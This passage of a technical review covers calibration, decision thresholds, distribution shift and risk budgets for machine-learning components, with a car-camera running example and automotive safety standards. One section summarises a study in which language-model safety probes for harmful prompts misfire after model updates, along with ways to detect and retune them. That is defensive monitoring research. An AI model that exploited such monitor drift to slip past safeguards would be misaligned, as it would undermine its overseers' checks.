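AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes the same limitation in medical data. On a diabetes data set where the disease was more common in the test population, one model seemed to outperform another by 0.089 on F1, an accuracy measure that depends on the threshold. The advantage disappeared once the other model used a threshold chosen for it on the original data.

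An engineer who knows that the factor is five doesn't need calibrated scores. They can reuse the old labelled frames, count every error five times and search for the best threshold again. Finding the factor without labels for the new frames is harder.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, solves this with a short loop. The loop starts from the error rate in the old labelled data. It corrects every new frame's stated probability with the formula above, averages the results to get a new estimate of the error rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This assumes that the stated probabilities were right under the old conditions.

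With calibrated probabilities, the loop finds the new error rate in the running example, 0.0087. With the component's raw probabilities, the estimate falls toward zero, even though errors have risen fivefold. Because the component is overconfident, its raw probabilities add up to only 22 errors on the new drive, so the first pass sharply lowers the estimated error rate. The loop then scales every probability down to match, the second pass finds about three errors, and the estimate keeps falling.

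Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, propose starting from the average stated probability on the old data instead of the observed frequency. They prove that, with enough data, the loop then stays where it is when nothing has changed. This helps with the raw component, but on the new drive the loop infers a fortyfold rise in the odds instead of a fivefold one. (By luck, multiplying the raw odds by forty leads to the right decisions in town, because it also offsets the component's overconfidence.)

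An older method uses only decisions, so it doesn't rely on probabilities. On the old drive, 91% of the frames with errors and 14.9% of the correct frames fell into band C, D or E. On the new drive, 15.5% of all frames did, and the only error rate that fits these figures is again 0.0087. Alexandari and colleagues compared a version of this method with the loop on CIFAR10, after strongly changing how common each of the ten classes was. The table shows the median squared error in the estimated change, using 8,000 labelled and 8,000 new images.

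| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Loop, uncalibrated scores | 0.0080 |
| Loop, temperature scaling | 0.0069 |
| Loop, temperature scaling plus a constant for each class | 0.0002 |
| Decisions only | 0.0013 |

The loop was about six times worse than the method that used only decisions when its scores were uncalibrated, and about six times better with the right calibration. Temperature scaling alone barely helped because the loop uses the average probability for each class, which could still be too high or too low. The added constants correct those averages. On photographs of eyes with and without diabetic damage, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, the loop improved accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with uncalibrated scores, 2.7 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with the added constants.

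### When the scores themselves change meaning

Fog makes errors more frequent and also changes the camera's images, so a frame that would have scored in band A on a clear day might now be as risky as one in band D. Because the images have changed, the formula above no longer applies. People who prefer tuned thresholds can object that calibration is also fitted to labelled frames from particular conditions, so a stated probability of 0.0001 carries over to new conditions no better than a cut-off does.

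The ranking of confidence scores may also get worse when conditions change. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs with increasingly severe artificial damage, and on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As conditions moved further from those in training, the gap between the classifiers and a perfect ordering grew. They conclude that abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases. However, part of the growth may come from noise rather than bad ranking, because damage makes some images ambiguous.

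When conditions change moderately, calibration often fails before ranking does. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that predicted whether a language model would solve a mathematics problem before it began to answer. Probes trained on English problems still ranked problems usefully in nine other languages, but their probabilities became less accurate. Training on a mixture of all ten languages, with the same total amount of data, reduced the ECE by 38% to 69%.

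The ranking can get worse too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested similar probes on medical questions. When the text changed from textbook style to three other styles, the AUROC fell by 0.095 on average.

Severe changes in conditions can worsen both accuracy and calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite photographs with artificial clouds. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. ECE averaged less than 0.04 on clear images but was above 0.2 for all but one model under moderate cloud. The models that were best calibrated on clear images were not reliably the best calibrated under cloud. At 15% accuracy, even a system with a perfect ranking could accept at most 15% of the images without an error.

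A ranking that survives a change in conditions is of limited use until the threshold is updated. If the change moves all the scores but keeps their order, a good threshold still exists, and engineers can find it with new labels, without retraining the network. Until they do, the car runs with the old threshold, which is now wrong, just as a car with outdated probabilities does.

Calibration can help a fixed threshold work better when conditions change. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) concerns a system that sorts failed software tests. Its threshold was based on costs and stayed the same in new domains. Well-chosen calibration helped more than reusing the threshold on raw scores, but no calibration method was best in every domain, and one brought no improvement over the raw scores. In *BELIEFRAG* (2026), a system answers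 a question once a score passes a threshold. The median raw score differed by as much as 0.352 across six data sets, and a calibration fitted on one of them reduced the difference to 0.048. That makes the threshold behave more consistently, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities are right, because some data sets may be harder than others.

Raw thresholds sometimes transfer as well. *SIEVES* (2026) chose one threshold on 3,695 example answers about images and applied it unchanged to five other data sets. The scores transferred in many cases, but the paper doesn't claim that the error rate stays under control.

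Mathematical guarantees weaken quickly when conditions change. Suppose a threshold guarantees a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering emails, gives the limit after a change as $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of legitimate emails, or the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, up to 6% of legitimate emails could trigger an alarm. The effect is proportionally much larger when the permitted error rate is very low, since an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.001 would raise a limit of 0.0003 to 0.0013.

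### Updating the model

A software update can make a tuned threshold wrong even if the roads stay the same and the update improves the component. Suppose the engineers set the raw component's cut-off at 0.00015, between bands B and C. The supplier then delivers a new version whose predicted probabilities are exactly right. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.94, and the ECE falls to zero. But band B's predicted risk rises from 0.00005 to 0.0004, which is above the cut-off, so the car now slows down for band B too and the total cost rises from 31,000 to 46,000.

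Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this problem in safeguards for language models. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, in two phases. In the first phase, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in another. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

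In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold.

The AUROC can change too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence scores identify a language model's bad answers before and after further training. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which is about 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On one question-answering data set, one score's ratio fell from 0.094 to −0.238, which is worse than a random order. Neither a new threshold nor an increasing correction can repair the ranking.

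If the ranking still holds, engineers can retune the threshold or bring each new version's scores back to a common scale. Retuning is simpler for a single switch. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons in the first phase, this brought the false alarm rate back to its target without any new labels. Measuring how many harmful prompts the safeguard now misses still requires labelled harmful prompts.

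A common scale is more useful when several functions use the score, because engineers can then correct the scores once after each update without changing any thresholds.

Scores can be tied to a false alarm rate instead of a probability of error. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that does this for security software at Cisco. A threshold of 0.3 flags 1% of harmless cases, 0.5 flags 0.1% and 0.7 flags 0.01%. For each new model version, the method sorts the scores of harmless cases and maps them to this scale. It needs no examples of attacks, which are rare and change quickly.

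Berlin tested it on credit card payments, using 59,706 legitimate payments to fit the scale and 139,315 to check it. For target false alarm rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the observed rates were within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At 0.01% the difference was 7.2%, but this was based on only 13 payments. The test covered one detector and did not include a series of real updates. Berlin also estimates that measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value requires about 64,000 harmless cases.

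This scale is a middle ground between calibrated probabilities and bare rankings. Unlike a bare ranking, it gives thresholds a lasting meaning. It also stays valid when attacks become more common, whereas a probability would not. But a car can't use it to determine whether a frame's risk is above 0.001, because that also depends on how common errors are and what scores they get. Someone still has to choose an acceptable false alarm rate, and choose again if the error rate or the consequences of a wrong decision change.

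The order of steps matters with either remedy. *ConformalGuard* recommends finishing and freezing the new model, then scoring fresh legitimate cases not used in training, and then recomputing the scale before deployment.

Comparisons between months need the same care. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. GPT-5.5 graded the same 48 answers 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4 under identical instructions. Anyone who changed graders between two months could have mistaken this for a decline in the answers. Rescoring a fixed set of cases with every version reveals such a change. A calibrated score would allow a direct comparison, but only if it was still calibrated in both months. A doubled average would then mean twice as many expected errors.

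### What monitoring can detect without labels

After a software update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, so any difference in the scores comes from the software. Shire and Kim used the mean and standard deviation of the new scores on stored harmless prompts to estimate the false alarm rate at the old threshold. In the first phase, across all the model layers they tested, this check detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected more of those cases than the first check did, but cleared only 54% of the others.

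Changes in the world are harder to detect because the cases are new. If only the frequency of errors has changed, Saerens and colleagues can test for it by measuring how much better the revised frequency fits the new data than the old frequency does. They trained a network on two equally common classes of artificial data, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the proportions varied. The test detected the change in all ten runs at each of eight unequal proportions, and raised no false alarms in ten runs where the proportions were still equal.

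In the running example the signal is much weaker. The fivefold rise in errors increases the share of frames in bands C, D and E only from 15.0% to 15.5%. Band E alone is a better indicator, since its share grows from 1.0% to 1.4%. But drizzle could produce the same increases by lowering the scores of frames where the path is clear. The car should slow down for more bands if there are more people on the road, but it may already be slowing down too often if the cause is only drizzle. The scores alone don't show which has happened, so somebody has to label some of the new frames.

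Some failures do not change the scores. Suppose a new kind of electric scooter appears on the roads, and the network fails to detect it but still reports complete confidence. If this adds 100 errors among the 60,000 frames in band A, the total cost rises by 100,000 units, more than three times the original total of 31,000. Each frame gets the same score it would have had on an empty road, so a monitor that checks only the scores would not detect the failure.

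## Adding scores up into a quantitative risk budget

A risk budget usually sets its limits per hour of operation. To check the camera component against its share, engineers need an error rate, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. They can get one by counting errors on labelled recordings or, if the scores are calibrated, by adding up the error probabilities that the component outputs during driving.

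### Where safety standards use numbers

ISO 26262 starts with hazards at the level of the whole car. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

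For hardware, part 5 of the standard also requires a calculation. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain how it fits into the safety case for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. Engineers take the failure rates of parts from databases, work out how failures could combine into a dangerous one, and compare the result with the limit for the ASIL. The calculation accounts for diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests catch. If a part fails dangerously once in a million hours and its self-test catches 99% of those failures, undetected dangerous failures occur once in 100 million hours.

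IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, sets failure-rate limits for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). The limits are per hour for functions that work continuously and per demand for functions needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
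| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |

The standards require no such calculation for software. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that a software bug causes the same failure every time the same conditions recur, so an engineer who finds one should fix it, and measuring how often it occurs makes little sense. The standards prescribe working methods instead. At ASIL A, for example, ISO 26262 highly recommends measuring how many of the program's statements the tests execute, and at ASIL D it highly recommends a much stricter check of the program's logical conditions. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) adds that IEC 61508 doesn't require probabilities for software either,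 though an optional annex describes how to estimate them from past use of exactly the same program.

This approach suits neural networks badly, even though they are software. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image can change the network's answer, so its failures look about as random as those of hardware. Werling and colleagues say that fixing every known error can't work for perception, because intensive testing will always turn up another missed pedestrian. Both arguments support assigning the network a failure rate.

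ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor isn't good enough for the conditions. Patel and Jung (2026) write in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. It also mentions performance targets for individual components but doesn't define the term. Werling and colleagues complain that it suggests breaking the vehicle's limit down into component targets without clearly explaining how.

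### What the standards say about confidence scores

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both car standards to AI. Its August 2024 draft lists "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" among training measures such as data augmentation, in an informative annex, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. According to the introduction, the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its AI is safe. ISO published the final version in December 2024 and, by February 2026, had marked it for revision.

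Patel and Jung cite a requirement that affects both tuned thresholds and calibrated probabilities. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this and report it to the larger system's developers. This would clearly apply to a camera threshold that engineers have tested only in dry weather.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is using its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works with them, as the basis for regulation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that the agency planned a second for 2026 to apply this framework to each field of aviation. At the time of the first proposal, the agency had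 guidance and draft rules for AI but no binding rules.

### Counting errors or adding up probabilities

On the test drive in the running example, the car accepted the 85,000 frames in bands A and B and was wrong on 16 of them. The budget entry is therefore one error in about 5,300 accepted frames. The engineers needed labels and a fixed threshold to calculate this rate, but not calibrated scores. They can allow for the limited sample by entering the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate.

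The alternative is to add up the stated error probabilities $q_i$ of all accepted frames:

$$\text{expected accepted errors} = \sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} q_i$$

The raw component's 60,000 frames in band A contribute 0.6 expected errors and its 25,000 frames in band B contribute 1.25, for a total of 1.85. The true number of errors is almost nine times as high. The recalibrated probabilities sum to 16.

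This sum doesn't require independent errors, since expected values add up whether or not the errors cluster. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum, and for a given sum it is lower if errors come in long runs. The sum can be right by luck if the component overstates the risk in band A by as many errors as it understates the risk in band B.

Counting is the better method while the car drives in conditions like those of the test. But suppose it moves to a district with more parked vans, where 20,000 of the 85,000 accepted frames fall into band A and 65,000 into band B. If each band keeps its error rate, 28 errors now get through. The old count still gives 16, whereas calibrated probabilities add up to 28 without any new labels. Engineers can correct the count by counting errors separately in each band and scaling each count to the band's new number of frames, which amounts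 to using a calibration curve.

A live risk estimate also needs probabilities. Suppose a car limits the risk it takes on each trip and has just driven for ten minutes with every frame in band B. At ten frames a second, that is 6,000 frames, with 2.4 expected errors. Using the average rate from the test drive would give only 1.1, and using the raw stated probabilities would give 0.3. Nobody can count the actual errors in time because the frames are unlabelled.

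Some safety researchers factor calibration into their estimate of how often a network is right. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* uses the example of a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample gives a cautious estimate of 96%. The institute then lowers this to about 95% by combining it with a Brier score of 0.004, which it takes as a sign of very good calibration. The extra caution does no harm, but the reasoning is weak. The network missed ten signs, and calibration doesn't change that number. A low Brier score is also poor evidence of calibration when errors are rare, as with the raw component's score of 0.00174.

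### One budget for several components

Suppose the car also has a network that reads traffic lights. Its errors are as serious as the camera component's, its fallbacks are just as disruptive, and its stated probabilities are correct.

| Band | Frames | Errors | True and stated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70,000 | 7 | 0.0001 |
| Q | 20,000 | 20 | 0.001 |
| R | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Together, the two components may let through at most 43 errors, and the engineers want as few fallbacks as possible. They could split the error budget equally, raise a single threshold on both components' stated probabilities until they reach the limit, or choose the cut-offs by the true error rates.

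| Method | Accepted bands | Accepted errors | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the budget each | A, B, P | 23 | 45,000 |
| One threshold on the raw stated probabilities | A, B, C, P | 43 | 35,000 |
| One threshold on the true error rates | A, B, P, Q | 43 | 25,000 |

Bands C and Q contain 20 errors each, but Q has twice as many frames. Accepting Q instead of C therefore avoids 10,000 fallbacks without accepting more errors. This isn't visible in the raw scores because the camera component's risk estimate for band C is 0.0003, while the true rate is 0.002. The threshold on the raw scores stays within the budget, but it allocates some of the allowed errors to the wrong component.

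The same reasoning works for any number of components. If one of them cuts off at a true error rate of 0.002 and another at 0.0005, the engineers can reject 100 more frames at the first cut-off, which prevents 0.2 errors, and accept 400 more at the other, which adds 0.2. They have saved 300 fallbacks for free. Such trades remain possible until all the cut-offs are at the same true error rate. In mathematical terms, the engineers minimise

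$$\sum_k F_k + \mu \sum_k E_k$$

where $F_k$ and $E_k$ are the fallbacks and accepted errors of component $k$, and $\mu$ is the number of fallbacks worth making to prevent one more error. The solution is to fall back whenever the true error probability exceeds $1/\mu$. This is Chow's rule again, except that the threshold comes from the size of the budget instead of from known costs.

If the scores are calibrated, whoever manages the budget can send the same threshold to every team. Without calibrated scores, each team has to measure how many errors get through at each number of fallbacks, and someone has to find the points where the teams' curves have the same slope. This gives the same result but takes more coordination, and adding or updating a component can mean changing every threshold.

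The single threshold also depends on both kinds of error doing equal harm. If a missed red light does twice as much harm as a missed obstacle, the light reader's threshold should be half the error probability used for obstacles. The total can also overstate the number of fallbacks, because the car slows down only once when both components trigger a slowdown at the same moment.

Werling and colleagues divide their budget by hazard scenario. They reserve a provisional share of the vehicle's limit for each scenario at the start of a project, and move shares between scenarios later if the system performs better in some than in others.

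### From frame errors to a hazard rate

The camera component makes 16 errors in 85,000 accepted frames. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is 6.8 errors per hour of accepted frames. The rate per hour of driving is 5.8, because the car falls back on 15% of frames. SIL 1, the least demanding level of IEC 61508, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, but that limit isn't comparable with the camera's error rate because a wrong frame is not yet a dangerous failure.

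Most frames with detection errors do no harm because the camera soon captures another. Suppose a person becomes visible 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop. It has roughly two seconds, or 21 frames, to detect the person and still stop in time. Missing the person in one frame hardly matters, but missing them in more than 21 consecutive frames leads to a collision unless the person moves.

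Even then, the outcome depends on how late the car brakes. If it starts to brake with ten metres left, it hits the person at about 26 km/h instead of 50. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, not just whether it detects it in time. Counting every late detection as a complete failure would overstate the risk.

For hazards that occur as separate events, they calculate the rate of injuries as

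$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \times p_b \times p_c \times p_i$$

where $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs per hour, $p_b$ is the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, $p_c$ the probability that this leads to a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. In an example with illustrative numbers, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. The car always hits it if it fails to react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the budget allows one death in a billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in only one of every two million encounters.

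Converting the camera component's errors into an injury rate takes similar steps. Suppose the errors come in runs of ten and each run is one incident, which gives about 0.7 incidents an hour. Suppose also that one incident in 1,000 lasts long enough to threaten a collision, that other people prevent nine in ten of those collisions, and that one in ten of the rest causes a severe injury. The car would then cause about seven severe injuries in a million hours. Werling and colleagues' illustrative figure for human drivers is 0.15 in a million hours, so the car's rate would still be about 45 times higher.

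The last three factors are guesses that together lower the hazard rate by a factor of 100,000, while the raw component's miscalibration changes it by a factor of nine. Engineers who want a credible rate may therefore learn more by studying how long errors last and what they lead to than by refining the scores.

The count from the test drive already reflects exposure, meaning how often obstacles appeared on that drive, so multiplying it by the frequency of obstacles would include exposure twice. If ordinary driving involves fewer pedestrians than the test drive did, the engineers have to adjust the count for the difference.

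ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL from classes of severity, exposure and controllability rather than directly from a hazard rate, so Werling and colleagues had to translate their estimates back into those classes. Their result for the partly blocked lane was ASIL B.

### Updating the safety argument with new evidence

Three studies from 2026 show how evidence from recordings or operation could keep such estimates up to date. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose counting a component's hits and misses separately for each driving situation and weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. When the situation is uncertain, their method splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

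They tested this with an object detector on 10,000 street images. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a detection rate of 65%. The rate was also 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only five of 22 people. The method's estimate for those conditions is 25%, because it adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to every count. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the detector does much worse there than it does on average.

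This method handles a changing mix of situations without confidence scores, which weakens the case for summing probabilities. It has the same limits as setting a separate threshold for each situation. Herd and colleagues also found that wrongly labelled clear-day images made the estimates for rare, difficult situations too optimistic. The method still assigns the same risk to every case within a situation, whereas good confidence scores would differ between riskier and safer cases.

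In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) update confidence in a safety claim while the system runs. Their claim concerned a traffic-cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. In a driving simulator, they checked ten frames at a time and recorded a violation whenever the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations slowly raised the belief that the claim was true, and violations lowered it immediately. When badly placed cones hid one another, belief dropped quickly and then took much longer to recover.

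The researchers chose this imbalance because they want a quick response to signs of danger more than an exact statistical update. The result is a reasonable trigger for an investigation, but it no longer estimates how often the detector fails, so it shouldn't go into a risk budget. The method also needs the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road. And it assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the next, even though a badly placed cone may stay in view for several groups.

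Patel and Jung tested whether a tuned threshold still meets its performance target in new conditions. They used lidar detectors that each combined four networks, and rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. The target limited the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame. They chose thresholds in one condition and applied them unchanged in another, for instance from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, or from one data set and its detector to another.

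In rain, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% under one threshold chosen for a limit of 10%, even though the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. From the first data set to the second, the AUROC of one uncertainty score rose from 0.749 to 0.905, yet the share of wrong detections under the transferred thresholds exceeded every limit for which a threshold could be chosen. The second detector generally gave lower uncertainty values, so the old thresholds accepted too many of its mistakes. Calibrating each detector on its own data could correct this shift. But in rain the values had hardly shifted. Instead, a larger share of the detections was wrong, and a calibration fitted in clear weather would not have allowed for that.

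The thresholds that met a 1% limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can easily avoid false detections by reporting almost nothing, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

These results treat every frame as independent, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. When the researchers counted whole recordings as the independent units, only 5 of 240 tests gave a clear answer, compared with 168 when they counted frames. All five concerned the 10% limit. The smallest number of independent recordings that can show an error rate below $\alpha$, with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, is

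$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

and that is only enough if none of the recordings contains an accepted error. For a limit of 1%, Patel and Jung needed at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. Their two data sets had 150 and 45. For a limit of 0.1%, choosing the threshold alone would take 2,995.

### Demonstrating very small probabilities

People who prefer counting have a strong objection to putting stated probabilities into a risk budget. If a component's stated error probability is one in ten million, hardly anyone can collect enough labelled cases to check it. The total may then look precise even though nobody has tested the numbers that were added up.

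Counting failures at a single threshold has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. In the running example, the 16 accepted errors are consistent with a true average of 9 to 26, if the frames are independent. The six errors in band A are consistent with an average of about 2 to 13, a proportionally much wider range. Checking each band to the same relative precision as the total would take about 16 errors per band, which means about 160,000 frames in band A alone. Calibration needs more data because the error rate has to be checked in every band, not just across all of them together.

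Neither method gets anywhere near the rates that the strictest budgets require. For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues calculate that the system would need about two million encounters without a failure to support a failure probability of one in two million. They use the estimate

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{failures}+1}{\text{trials}+2}$$

which stays above zero even if no failure has occurred. Staging the scenario two million times on a test track is out of the question.

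Kaindl and Kramer hope to use learning theory to put upper limits on a classifier's true error rate. Engineers could then carry these limits through the hazard analysis and compare the result with the tolerable rate. But they concede that the limits available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors, so the approach is for now a research proposal.

BMW's engineers rely on redundancy instead. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each decide whether to brake, and the car brakes if at least two of them agree. If the sensors fail independently with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the vote fails with probability

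$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

Suppose three sensors miss the obstacle in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 trials respectively. The estimated failure probability of the vote is then about one in 90,000. Supporting that estimate by testing the complete system would take around 100,000 trials. For an estimate of one in two million, each sensor would need about 2,450 trials without a failure. The calculation uses counted failures and yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't require calibrated confidence scores.

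This approach requires the sensors to fail independently, and shared causes of failure can eliminate the whole reduction in testing. If both sensors failed together in one encounter in 100,000, that would be 20 times the permitted failure probability. Showing by testing alone that joint failures stay within the limit would again take millions of encounters.
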